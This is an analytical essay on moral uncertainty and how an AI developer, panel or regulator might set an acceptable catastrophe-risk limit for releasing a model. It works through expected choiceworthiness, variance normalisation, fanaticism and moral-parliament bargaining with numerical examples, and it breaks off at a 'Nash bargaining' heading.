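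Harman's main argument concerns people who have no moral doubts. Max works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its finances. If people should act on their moral credences, Max should kill and would not deserve blame for it. But he clearly does deserve blame, because he knows he is killing innocent people. Harman thinks he would deserve it even if his belief were well justified, for instance by the word of people he had good reason to trust. She concludes that moral credences are usually irrelevant to what a person should do.

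She allows an exception when a moral opinion is evidence about the facts. If an adviser with sound moral views thinks there is a 10% chance that pressing a button is gravely wrong, the button may well hurt someone. A company's directors would likewise have reason to hesitate if an ethics adviser they trusted had unexplained doubts about a release.

In *Normative Externalism* (2019), Weatherson also holds that people should live up to the correct principles rather than their own. In *Running Risks Morally* (2014), he accepts that a baker must not use syrup from a bottle that might contain arsenic, but denies that someone who is almost sure that eating meat is permissible must avoid steak in case it is wrong. He thinks avoiding it for that reason would show "moral fetishism", a concern with avoiding wrongdoing as such rather than with whatever makes acts wrong.

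He adds that playing it safe is rarely an option in public policy, because a legislator who bans something also takes a moral risk. Withholding an AI model that would save lives might also be wrong, so a developer that counts moral credences has to compare the moral stakes of releasing it with those of withholding it.

### Why uncertain people still need a rule

MacAskill and colleagues reply with the case of Susan, a doctor with one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. She knows what the drug will do, but thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count fully or not at all.

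| Option | Value if chimpanzees don't count | Value if they count fully | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it all to the human | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split it | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| Give it all to the chimpanzee | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Susan can be certain that splitting the drug is not the best option, but either alternative risks a serious wrong. MacAskill and colleagues therefore distinguish what she ought to do according to the true moral theory from what she ought to do when she does not know which theory is true.

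This distinction helps answer one of Weatherson's arguments. He considers the principle that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is certainly permissible. Someone who is sure of this principle and almost sure that eating meat is permissible could deduce that eating meat is wrong, which contradicts their belief. The contradiction disappears if the risk makes eating meat unreasonable rather than wrong. Weatherson is unpersuaded because he doesn't find it plausible that such a meat-eater is irrational but in no way immoral. As for fetishism, MacAskill and colleagues think a good person can care both about doing right and about the things that make acts right, such as other people's welfare.

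Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, deals with Bob differently. He thinks the probability of a moral claim matters, rather than Bob's credence in it, and he puts the probability that women have a "proper role" at about zero. He also argues that people who don't know what morality requires can still try their best to do it, and need a rule for doing so. They can't use "Do what the true theory requires" as that rule, because they don't know which theory is true. Sepielli assumes that his critics also weigh the chances of different moral views when they face hard choices.

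This reply is strong when the developer really is unsure, because directors who disagree about whether future generations count cannot follow an instruction to use the correct theory. But it does not help with people like Max, who are sure but mistaken.

### Leaders who are sure of a mistaken theory

Suppose a company's leaders are certain that replacing humanity with happier AI systems would be no loss, and release a model they think has a 30% chance of killing everyone. Harman and Weatherson would call the release wrong if the leaders' theory is mistaken, however sincerely the leaders believe it. Harman would also blame the leaders, because they know they are risking eight billion lives.

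If only the leaders' own credences count, they have done what they should. MacAskill and colleagues would reply that such certainty is unreasonable because ethics is difficult, thoughtful people disagree about it, and people are overconfident about most things. Those who say they are 98% certain are wrong about 30% of the time. Still, leaders who stayed certain would be acting rationally in one sense that MacAskill and colleagues discuss, since people can pursue even immoral aims rationally.

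Sepielli can condemn the release if the leaders' theory is improbable. But on his account, people who state a probability express their own confidence. The leaders would put the probability of their theory at 100% and their critics might put it near zero, so the two sides would still have to settle whose judgement to use.

Russell (2020), in a review also titled *Normative Externalism*, suggests a middle position, on which people are blameless if they do their best with the evidence they have and should have. Weatherson's main example of a sincere fanatic is Robespierre, who sent people to the guillotine on flimsy pretexts during the French Revolution. Russell thinks Robespierre fails this test because he ignored the evidence in front of him. A developer's leaders would presumably fail it too if they hired only people who agreed with them. If they had sought out their critics, they might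 pass, but their model would be just as dangerous, which is a good reason to look beyond their own credences, whatever one thinks about blame.

### Philosophers, employees and the public

Moral philosophers are worth consulting because they have studied the arguments. Nearly 1,800 philosophers answered the 2020 PhilPapers survey. When asked to choose among consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology (which includes most theories of rights), about a third accepted or leaned towards each.

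These shares are a poor substitute for credences because they do not show how confident anyone was. Virtue ethics, which focuses on good character, also gives no numerical limit on risk, and consequentialists disagree about whether future people count, which can change the limit from 97% to well below 1%. A more useful survey would ask philosophers to divide their credence among the theories that matter for judging extinction risk.

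Employees know the technology better than most philosophers. But they chose to work for the company, its leaders chose to hire them, and many own shares in it. MacAskill and colleagues list vested interests and peer influence among the sources of moral bias, and add that people often fail to correct for a bias even after learning about it.

The public has a claim to be heard because it will bear the risk, but good evidence about how much catastrophe risk people would accept from AI is hard to find. A survey question about "a 1% chance of extinction", like a limit on risk, means little until its terms are specified, including what people would get in return. The answers would also mix moral views with guesses about AI's benefits. To learn the public's moral credences, researchers would have to ask separately about moral questions, such as whether it is bad in itself if later generations never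 exist.

### Utilitarians at AI companies

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks employees' moral views already endanger humanity. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), he claims that a large fraction of people developing AI hold or lean towards total utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total well-being they produce and so could favour replacing humans with happier AI systems.

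Hendrycks calls the influence of utilitarian employees an "insider threat" and thinks they could be dangerous without wanting human extinction. Suppose the public votes to keep humans in control of society. Employees who thought this would deprive future AI systems of too much wellbeing might release models capable of taking over, and accept some risk of extinction to do so.

As evidence that utilitarians are over-represented, he lists personal ties, such as marriages and shared houses, between senior staff at Anthropic, a leading AI company, and founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. He adds that effective altruists have preferentially hired utilitarians at other AI companies and hold the main leadership positions on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He gives no figures for these further claims and offers no survey of employees. Marriages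 and shared houses are weak evidence of anyone's moral theory, and people can support effective altruism without being utilitarians.

The essay's only estimates of how many people hold such views come from Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley. He thinks about 10% of people working in AI would accept human extinction because they expect AI to be morally better than humans, and about 5% because they expect it to be fitter to survive. Hendrycks does not explain how Critch reached these figures, so they are best treated as guesses. They cover AI professionals as a whole, not specifically the people who decide on releases. There is also no comparable figure for the public, so they aren't evidence that such views are more common in AI than elsewhere. But if the 10% is roughly right, it is worrying, because a handful of senior people can decide whether to release a model.

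Having more utilitarians may also not make a company more reckless. If safety work lowers the risk by 10% a year, a launch is acceptable at a 19% risk under the earlier model that counts only living people. Under the model that aims for humanity's long-term survival, the acceptable risk is below 1% when other dangers are small. Total utilitarians would therefore often be the most cautious people at the company, unless they expected AI successors to have very good lives.

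Commenters make a similar point in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a discussion of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. One says that effective altruists are "almost obsessively" concerned about human extinction, and that a utilitarian might want humans to stay in control because AI systems may be incapable of wellbeing or may suffer. Another argues that anyone who wants flourishing AI successors still has to solve alignment, because a misaligned superintelligence would pursue arbitrary goals instead of wellbeing. Someone replies that the superintelligence could still pursue its own wellbeing if that were its goal.

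The strongest reply is that Hendrycks assumes impartiality must be wrong because it leads to a conclusion most people dislike. Slave owners would also have disliked its conclusions about slavery, so unpopularity is poor evidence against a moral theory. But Hendrycks also objects that a small group should not gamble with everyone's future on a theory most people reject, and this objection holds even if the theory is true.

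His own remedy is open to the same complaint. He wants AI systems to follow "Eigenism", a theory that says people should care more about those they are more closely connected to. Once AI can do most AI research, he thinks the US government might block utilitarian influence inside companies. One commenter reports that the paper setting out Eigenism gives a family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. Even if that reading is unfair, a company that adopted Eigenism would also be deciding for everyone on the basis of a disputed theory.

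### Who should set the limit

Experts on AI policy mostly oppose letting companies set limits alone. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts, 268 from an OECD network and 111 AI researchers from outside it. In September and October 2024, 166 of them rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
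|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, and eventually governments | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The experts strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies may downplay risks to stay within a limit (1.44). They wanted input from academic institutions (1.43) more than from the public (0.66), and some warned that the public often lacks technical knowledge. This lack of knowledge is a good reason not to ask the public how likely a catastrophe is, but a weaker reason to ignore its views on what would make a risk worth taking.

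These experts were not a random sample, and the researchers warn that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The researchers did not ask how much risk was acceptable or which moral theories the experts believed. They also ran a public consultation, but only 45 people took part, far too few to represent the public.

Koessler and colleagues favour regulators because a catastrophe would harm people outside the company, which gives the company too little reason to avoid it. This fits fairly well with the survey, since a regulator could have the final say and still take its moral credences from a mixed panel. This arrangement would not secure the consent of people in other countries, but it would at least keep those who profit from a release from choosing the credences.

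### Choosing credences to get an answer

A company that sets its own credences can often get the limit it wants. Suppose two theories both give a safe release a value of 1. The lenient theory gives a catastrophe a value of −4, so that theory's risk limit is 20%. The strict theory gives it a value of −999, so that theory's limit is 0.1%. If the values are comparable across theories and the company averages them, weighted by credence, the limit is as follows.

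| Credence in the strict theory | Limit |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 0.96% |
| 20% | 0.49% |
| 50% | 0.20% |

If assessors put a model's risk at 1.5%, a company with a 10% credence in the strict theory must hold the model back. A company with a 5% credence may release it, and nobody could prove that the company was lying about its credence.

The company could also leave its credence at 10% and change the strict theory's value for a catastrophe from −999 to −99, which would raise the limit from 0.96% to 6.9%. Or it could promise to give every theory equal weight and then split the lenient theory into four versions. The strict theory's weight would fall from a half to a fifth, and the limit would more than double.

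Publishing the credences therefore helps only if the company also publishes its list of theories and the values it assigns under each. It should do so before anyone estimates the model's risk, and explain any later change. Outside review would also help. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could guard against artificially low risk estimates by requiring external assessors, or by having different people estimate different steps towards a biological attack. Similarly, one panel could set the credences and another the values, without either knowing what limit would result. The company should not choose the panels, because choosing people whose views it knows is almost the same as choosing the credences.

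A panel's members will rarely agree on one number, so it is more honest to report a range. If their credences in the strict theory run from 5% to 20%, the limit lies between 0.49% and 1.8%. A model with a 0.3% risk passes at every credence in that range, and one with a 3% risk fails at every credence. Whether a model with a 1% risk passes depends on which credence is used, and a company free to choose would pick the most lenient. Requiring the company to use the strictest limit would prevent this, but would let one panel member with an extreme view block a release. Dropping the most extreme answers at both ends, under a rule fixed in advance, would reduce that problem.

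## Setting the limit by expected choiceworthiness

A panel that has agreed on its credences still has to turn them into one limit. The best-known way is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. Ted Lockhart and Jacob Ross developed early versions of this rule. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord 2018) defends it for cases where every theory measures how much better one option is than another and those amounts can be compared across theories.

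### The case for the rule

The obvious alternative, following the theory with the highest credence, makes the choice depend on how finely the theories are divided. Suppose a panel has a credence of 0.4 in a theory that counts only living people, 0.3 in one that counts future people and 0.3 in a theory of rights. It would follow the first theory. But if someone pointed out that the first theory comes in two slightly different versions, each with a credence of 0.2, the panel would have to drop it, even though nobody's moral views had changed.

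Treating every variant as a separate theory leads to worse results. MacAskill and Ord imagine Tracy, who has a credence of 2% in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which favours the worse off. All 98 versions oppose the option that utilitarianism recommends, but utilitarianism is her favourite single theory, so she would have to choose that option while 98% sure it was wrong.

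She could instead choose whichever option is most likely to be permissible. This rule avoids the problem of counting theories, but it ignores how wrong each option might be. If a developer had 51% credence that withholding a model is slightly wrong and 49% credence that releasing it is gravely wrong, the rule would require her to release it.

MacAskill and colleagues also argue that people should handle moral uncertainty the same way they handle other kinds of uncertainty. Someone who hasn't worked out the 1,000th digit of π should pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if that digit is 7, even though the answer is a necessary truth. People also may not know whether their uncertainty is moral or factual. For example, Sophie wonders whether chickens are persons, but can't tell whether she is unsure about their minds or about what makes something a person. It would be odd if she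 had to find out which before deciding what to eat. A developer who wonders whether digital minds matter could easily be in the same position.

### The combined limit

For each theory, let *G* be how much better a successful release is than the alternative, and *L* how much worse a catastrophe is than the alternative. (Earlier, *G* stood for the total value of a successful release.) If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the theory values the release at (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* compared with the alternative. The rule multiplies this by the credence *c* in the theory, adds up the results for all theories (written Σ), and permits the release if

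Σ*c*[(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*] ≥ 0.

Solving for *p* gives the combined limit:

*p* ≤ Σ*cG* / Σ*c*(*G* + *L*).

Each theory's stakes are *G* + *L*, and its own limit is *G*/(*G* + *L*). Its *G* is therefore its own limit multiplied by its stakes, so the combined limit is also

Σ(*c* × stakes × own limit) / Σ(*c* × stakes).

This limit is an average of the theories' own limits, each weighted by credence in the theory times the theory's stakes, so it always lies between the strictest and the most lenient.

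### A worked example

No published work seems to apply this formula to an AI release, so this example uses assumed inputs. The living-people theory has a credence of 0.4 and a limit of 29%, Jones's figure for an AI that speeds up growth and halves the death rate. The future-people and rights theories each have a credence of 0.3, with limits of 0.1% and one in a million respectively. In all three cases, the alternative is never releasing the AI. Like the 29%, the result is a limit on total risk from the whole technology.

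If the stakes are equal, the combined limit is about 11.6%. Nearly all of that comes from the living-people theory, which contributes 0.4 × 29% = 11.6%. Making the other two theories stricter would hardly change the limit, even if they allowed no risk.

If the future-people theory's stakes are 1,000 times larger, the limit becomes

(0.4 × 0.29 + 0.3 × 1,000 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.000001) / (0.4 + 300 + 0.3) ≈ 0.14%.

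| Stakes: living people | Stakes: future people | Stakes: rights | Combined limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 11.6% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.14% |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.039% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.069% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 29% |

As a theory's stakes grow, the combined limit moves closer to that theory's own limit, which can raise the combined limit. The limit is higher in the fourth row than in the third because the future-people theory allows more risk than the rights theory.

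### Comparing stakes across theories

The credences are the same throughout that table, but the limit varies by a factor of more than 700. The panel therefore needs a basis for saying that one theory's stakes are 1,000 times another's. A theory's recommendations do not provide that basis, because multiplying all of its values by ten would leave every recommendation the same.

Even similar theories can be hard to compare. MacAskill and colleagues consider a utilitarian who values a life by its length in years and a prioritarian who values it by the square root of that length. Giving nine more years to a 16-year-old adds 9 units for the utilitarian and 1 for the prioritarian (√25 − √16). Giving nine years to a 64-year-old also adds 9 for the utilitarian, but only about 0.54 for the prioritarian (√73 − √64). If we assume the two agree about the value of saving a life, one prioritarian unit is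 worth 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the second.

Other comparisons seem straightforward because the two theories disagree only about whose welfare counts. If one version of utilitarianism includes animals and another doesn't, for example, it is natural to assume that a human life matters equally on both. By the same reasoning, a living person should matter as much on the future-people theory as on the living-people theory. If 10<sup>16</sup> people are still to come, the stakes are then about a million times larger on the future-people theory, and the combined limit in the example is almost exactly 0.1%.

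This makes the 11.6% figure hard to defend. For the stakes to be equal, someone who came to believe that future people matter would also have to conclude that each living person matters about a million times less than they had thought.

Critics object that one theory will then dominate the others. MacAskill and colleagues reply that nobody would make this objection about a factual hypothesis. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, that possibility would have dominated any decision about the test, but this was no reason to treat destroying the planet as less bad than it would be.

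Rights are harder to compare with welfare. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues that the comparison should depend on the theories' content, including what explains their judgements, as well as on the values they assign. He suggests that a reason found in two theories should normally have the same strength in both. A rights theory could then count the same loss from each death as the living-people theory does, and add a further wrong for killing. Suppose this makes the rights theory's stakes 100 times those of the living-people theory. With the future-people theory's stakes at a million, the combined limit stays at about 0.1%. MacAskill and colleagues think Tarsney begs the question against sceptics, who deny that people need any belief about how strong a reason is on different theories.

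Their own view is that a name like "utilitarianism" covers many theories that rank options identically but differ in how much everything matters. Someone who used to favour friends over strangers may decide that strangers matter as much as friends did, or that friends matter only as much as strangers did. The first change raises the stakes and the second lowers them. Someone unsure which of the two resulting theories is right should divide their credence between them.

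This can leave the limit very unclear. Suppose the panel thinks the future-people theory's stakes are equally likely to match those of the other two theories or to be 1,000 times larger. If the panel fixes the other theories' stakes at 1, the future-people theory's stakes average 500.5 and the limit is about 0.18%. If it fixes the future-people theory's stakes at 1, the others average about 0.5 and the limit is about 9%. To choose between these limits, the panel has to decide whether it is unsure how much future people matter or how much everything else does.

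### Giving every theory an equal say

When theories really are incomparable, one response is to rescale them so that equal credence gives equal influence. Lockhart proposed treating the best option as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to theories that sort almost everything into two categories. In their example, Sophie has a 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. If Lockhart's rule covers all possible options, it treats a lie as being as bad as that outcome, and so forbids her to lie to a murderer to save her family.

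MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, which measures how widely a theory's values spread around their average. This means subtracting the average from each value and dividing by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. They give two arguments that this gives theories equal influence. First, a theory that values all options equally has no influence, and the standard deviation measures how far a theory is from that. Second, when nothing is yet known about how credence is divided, equalising variance makes a tiny increase in a theory's credence equally valuable according to each theory. They recommend the method only for theories that cannot be compared, and think it gets the stakes wrong for theories that can.

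They tentatively apply the normalization to the options available in a given decision, since nobody can survey every conceivable option. An AI release may involve only two options, releasing the model or withholding it. Suppose a theory values withholding at 0 and releasing at *v*. The average is *v*/2, and the standard deviation is half the size of *v*. Dividing by the standard deviation makes releasing 2 units better than withholding if *v* is positive and 2 units worse if *v* is negative, whatever the size of *v*. The rule then picks the option favored by theories with more total credence, as in a majority vote weighted by credence.

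In the example, all three theories permit a risk below one in a million. Between one in a million and 0.1%, the living-people and future-people theories, which have a combined credence of 0.7, support release. Above 0.1%, only the living-people theory, with a credence of 0.4, supports it. The limit is therefore 0.1%. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible gives the same limit, although MacAskill and colleagues reject that rule because it ignores stakes.

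Adding a third option can reverse the result. Suppose the developer could also release the model without safeguards, for the same benefits but with a 20% risk. All three theories rank this below an ordinary release with a 1% risk. But under the two strict theories, it is so much worse than either other option that equalising the theories' variance leaves very little difference between an ordinary release and withholding. The ordinary release now ranks first, and the limit rises from 0.1% to more than 13%. A company could therefore get permission to release a model by listing a reckless plan it never intended to carry out.

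MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that adding or removing an option can change which of the others wins. They think this is less serious than the problems of surveying all conceivable options, partly because theories, unlike voters, cannot misstate their rankings. That reply doesn't help here, because the company chooses which options are compared.

They also leave open how to apply their method when the facts are uncertain. They tentatively suggest having moral theories evaluate outcomes, then taking a single average over both moral and factual uncertainty. If the panel equalises variance over the three possible outcomes (a successful release, no release and a catastrophe), weighted equally, the limit in the example is about 12.4%. Applying the same principle of equal say to options instead gives a limit of 0.1%.

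### Theories that only rank or only forbid

Some theories rank murder as worse than lying without implying how much worse. For these, MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda rule from voting theory, which scores each option by the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it. If a theory ranks delaying a model first, withholding it forever second and releasing it now third, the scores are 2, 0 and −2. They then scale these scores to have the same variance as the values of other theories. With only two options, this method is again a majority vote.

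A moral theory's ranking of extinction as the worst outcome does not imply a risk limit. To set one, somebody has to judge at what probabilities of extinction releasing the model is still better than withholding it, and the ranking does not include that judgement.

Theories that only forbid create the opposite problem. If a theory holds that killing is infinitely wrong, even a tiny credence in it lowers the combined limit to zero. *Absolutist AI* proposes rounding small expected breaches to zero, which would avoid this. MacAskill and colleagues suggest treating an absolute theory as one that only ranks options. In the two-option example, a rights theory that forbade all risk would then have only 0.3 of the vote, and the limit would stay at 0.1%.

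Their other suggestion is to reconsider what the theories have in common. Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. If utilitarians and absolutists agree about the value of a life, the lie is infinitely bad on the absolutist view. If they instead agree about how bad a lie is, saving lives is almost worthless on the absolutist view and enormously valuable on the utilitarian one. With the figures MacAskill and colleagues use, Doug should lie if his credence in this second kind of utilitarianism is at least a 99th of his credence in absolutism. They admit that the first comparison seems more natural.

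### Fanaticism

A high-stakes theory can control the limit even when hardly anyone believes it. If the future-people theory's stakes are a million times larger than the others', reducing its credence from 0.3 to 0.001 raises the combined limit only from 0.10% to 0.12%. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. A theory that people take seriously, such as one with a credence of 0.3, ought to have a large effect when its stakes are high, so its influence is not fanaticism.

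*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One holds a collapsed person, and the other has a 50% chance of holding four people. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in a duty-based theory.

| Option | Utilitarian value | Duty-based value | Expected choiceworthiness |
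|---|---|---|---|
| Room that may hold four people | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Room with one person | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes to the one person because the theory with 1% credence assigns such large values. Szabo and colleagues prove that this can always happen when one maximises expected choiceworthiness. Whatever theories and options someone starts with, and however small a credence they set aside for new theories, some possible new theories would determine the ranking of the options by themselves.

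Fanaticism can make a limit on AI risk stricter or more lenient. The next table uses the version of the example with a 0.14% limit and adds a fourth theory with a credence of one in 1,000. This theory could be an absolute duty that permits no risk, or the view that happy digital minds will replace humanity, which allowed a 50% risk in an earlier example.

| Fourth theory's stakes (living people = 1) | Combined limit if it permits no risk | Combined limit if it permits a 50% risk |
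|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.14% | 0.30% |
| 1 million | 0.032% | 38% |
| 1 billion | 0.00004% | 50% |

So fanaticism can favour risk as well as caution. A developer who wanted to release a dangerous model could cite a small credence in an astronomically good future just as easily as a critic could cite a small credence in an absolute duty.

Infinite stakes are a worse problem because they leave the rule unable to recommend anything, as MacAskill and colleagues concede. For any option, a person should have some credence in a moral view on which it is infinitely right and some in a view on which it is infinitely wrong, so its expected choiceworthiness is undefined.

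### Replies to fanaticism

MacAskill and colleagues answer that the same problem arises with uncertainty about facts. In a well-known case, a mugger asks for someone's wallet and promises an astronomical reward. If the promise has any chance of being true, maximising expected value seems to require handing the wallet over. MacAskill and colleagues think a solution to this problem will probably solve the moral one too. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts that the proposed solutions carry over to the moral problem.

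One of those solutions is to bound value above and below, so that no stakes can be astronomical. A person can perhaps adopt bounded preferences, but Baker points out that people who are unsure about morality cannot put a bound on every theory they find credible. The total view, for instance, has no upper limit. Someone can divide their credence between a bounded and an unbounded version, but the unbounded one will still dominate. If half of the future-people theory's credence in the example goes to a version with stakes of 1 and half to one with stakes of a million, the limit is still about 0.1%.

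Normalisation prevents fanaticism because it removes differences in stakes. Baker considers that loss unacceptable, and the two-option case supports him. If we equalise variance across theories in that case, a theory on which a release is slightly disappointing has as much influence as an equally credible theory on which it is the worst act in history.

Another reply is to ignore tiny credences. Ross suggested that people should have at most an infinitely small credence in fanatical theories. MacAskill and colleagues find this overconfident, since respected philosophers have held absolutist views and new evidence could support them. A higher cutoff, such as one in 1,000, is easy to manipulate, because anyone could split the future-people theory, which has a credence of 0.3, into 301 versions that each fall below the cutoff. *Absolutist AI* objects that a similar rule for factual uncertainty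 would treat a tiny risk of killing one person and the same risk of killing a billion as equally negligible.

Szabo and colleagues propose a more careful version, the trimmed mean. For each option, it removes the theories that assign the highest and lowest values, up to a total credence of *k* at each end, and averages the rest. Theories with a combined credence of *k* or less can then never determine the result on their own. If *k* is 10%, the fourth theory in the table is removed and the limit returns to 0.14%.

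The choice of *k* can matter enormously, however. In the original three-theory example, with the future-people theory's stakes at 1,000 and withholding worth 0 on every theory, the trimmed mean gives these limits:

| *k* | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 0.14% | Nothing is removed |
| 30% | 16.6% | The future-people theory is removed for any risk above about 0.1% |
| 40% | 0.1% | The living-people theory is removed as well, leaving only the rights theory |

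Szabo and colleagues also consider the extreme case, in which each option gets its credence-weighted median value. They prove that this is never fanatical but acknowledge that a theory with more than half the credence then determines every choice, however much is at stake under the others. They lean towards a trimmed mean with a moderate *k*. This sensibly protects against theories hardly anyone believes, as long as the panel keeps *k* well below the credence of every theory it takes seriously.

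The last reply, which Ross also considered, is to accept the result. This is reasonable when the stakes are finite and there are good arguments for their size, as with Teller's worry about the atmosphere. It doesn't work for infinite stakes, because then there is no defined result to accept. Some philosophers use number systems in which infinite values can cancel out. Baker replies that this restores a definite answer, but that whichever theories have infinite stakes still determine it.

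### Aversion to risk

Expected choiceworthiness is neutral about risk, so a gamble is worth exactly its probability-weighted average. MacAskill and colleagues are open to dropping this neutrality if people should also be averse to risk when they are unsure of the facts. The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a rule that allows risk aversion. It starts with the value of the worst possible outcome and adds the value of each successive improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious person might square the chance, so that a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of 25%.

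For a single theory, a release is then acceptable if

(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>(*G* + *L*) ≥ *L*.

This lowers the living-people theory's limit from 29% to 15.7%. If withholding is certain to have a value of 0 on all three theories, their combined limit falls from 11.6% to about 2.5% when the theories have equal stakes, and from 0.14% to about 0.03% when the future-people theory's stakes are 1,000 times larger.

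Besides a shared unit, the calculation needs a ranking of outcomes from worst to best. That ranking depends on whether withholding is better or worse under one theory than under another, and the example stipulates that it is equally good under both. Risk aversion could also favour release if other dangers make withholding the riskier option.

Baker finds that Buchak's theory has serious trouble with fanaticism even when only the facts are uncertain. Squaring the probability gives a one-in-1,000 chance of the best outcome a weight of one in a million, but a benefit 1,000 times larger makes up for that reduction. The same rule gives a one-in-1,000 chance of the worst outcome a weight of about one in 500, twice the normal weight, so theories that predict enormous harm have even more influence.

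### Stochastic dominance

In later work, Tarsney has defended a rule that requires much less agreement about risk. It rejects any option that another option stochastically dominates, and permits the rest. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, a lottery ticket with a 2% chance of winning dominates one with a 1% chance of the same prize, however cautious the buyer is.

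For a developer, this rule forbids a release if a safer one would bring the same benefits at the same time. It usually doesn't settle whether to release at all. Releasing may turn out better than withholding, or much worse, so neither option dominates and the rule permits both at almost any level of risk.

He argues that the rule becomes more demanding once people account for their uncertainty about everything else that affects the value of the world. With enough background uncertainty, the option with the higher expected value often dominates, but people may still refuse gambles on tiny chances of astronomical rewards. This would keep much of the case for expected choiceworthiness without the fanaticism. But the background uncertainty has to be large compared with the stakes of the decision. An AI release that could determine whether humanity has a future has stakes about as large as any,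 so the argument may fail for the releases that most need a limit.

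## Setting the limit by moral parliament and other rules

A moral parliament doesn't require comparing stakes across theories, so a theory with enormous stakes cannot settle the limit alone. Each theory's influence depends on the credence assigned to it, and its delegates decide where to use that influence.

### Delegates who bargain

In the blog post *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, Bostrom (2009) offered the parliament as "a kind of metaphor" that seemed roughly right. Delegates for each moral theory bargain with one another and then vote, and the person acts on the result. A small group of delegates can still win on the issues most important to their theory by giving way on others. In Bostrom's example, someone has 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, and the parliament might have this person live selfishly but donate some income to research on existential risk.

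Majority voting would prevent this, because 90 egoists have no reason to offer ten utilitarians anything. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. The egoists then have a reason to bargain, because they believe the utilitarians' ten votes give them a 10% chance of winning. In fact, the parliament always takes the option with the most votes, which avoids the drawbacks of choosing at random.

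Newberry and Ord (2021) keep this arrangement in a fuller account, *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. The delegates believe that a lottery, which the paper calls "proportional chances voting", will decide the outcome. A plurality vote actually decides it, because a real lottery could select an option that almost no delegate had voted for. Real politicians would eventually notice the deception, but the delegates can remain unaware of it because they are imaginary.

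Newberry and Ord illustrate the method with Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has a credence of 40% that only human welfare counts, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates also counts, 10% that the welfare of all animals counts, and 20% that eating pork is forbidden. She would enjoy pork pie most, then clams, then lentil curry. The theory she finds most likely recommends the pie, while the clams have the best chance of being permissible, at 50%. But 60 of her 100 delegates strongly oppose the pie and ten strongly oppose the clams. None strongly oppose the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose it. This is an informal judgement, because they give no formula for how the bargaining ends.

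### Three release policies

No published work seems to apply a moral parliament to an AI risk limit, so this example uses assumed payoffs. The credences are the same as before, so the living-people theory gets 40 delegates and the future-people and rights theories get 30 each. The panel chooses among three policies, scored under each theory from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

| Policy | Living people | Future people | Rights |
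|---|---|---|---|
| Release at up to a 29% risk | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Staged release at up to a 0.1% risk | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No release without public consent | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

Staged release brings living people most of the benefits, but later. Under the rights theory, it is much better than a large gamble but still imposes a risk on people who have not agreed to it. Scores can be compared only within a column, so a 1 under one theory may not matter as much as a 1 under another.

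If all the delegates voted for their favourite policy, release at up to 29% would win with 40 votes. Delegates who expect a lottery have a reason to bargain. Without a deal, they would expect a 40% chance of that policy and a 30% chance of each of the others. This is called the random dictator outcome, because it is like letting one delegate, picked at random, decide. For the living-people theory it is worth

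0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.64.

It is worth 0.48 on the future-people theory and 0.45 on the rights theory. Of the three policies, only staged release beats these figures on every theory, so all 100 delegates should vote for it, which would set the limit at 0.1%.

The rights delegates gain very little from this deal. If they scored staged release at 0.4, the lottery would be worth 0.42 to them and they would refuse to make the vote for staged release unanimous. They could still agree that 90 delegates vote for staged release and ten for requiring consent. The three theories would then expect 0.72, 0.96 and 0.46, which is better for each than the lottery. But the plurality rule makes staged release certain to win, so the rights theory gets 0.4, less than the 0.42 its delegates expected from refusing. Large delegations bargain because they believe the vote is a lottery, but the plurality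 rule lets them avoid the full concession they agreed to. Even so, a real lottery would be worse when one of the options carries a 29% risk of extinction.

### Nash bargaining

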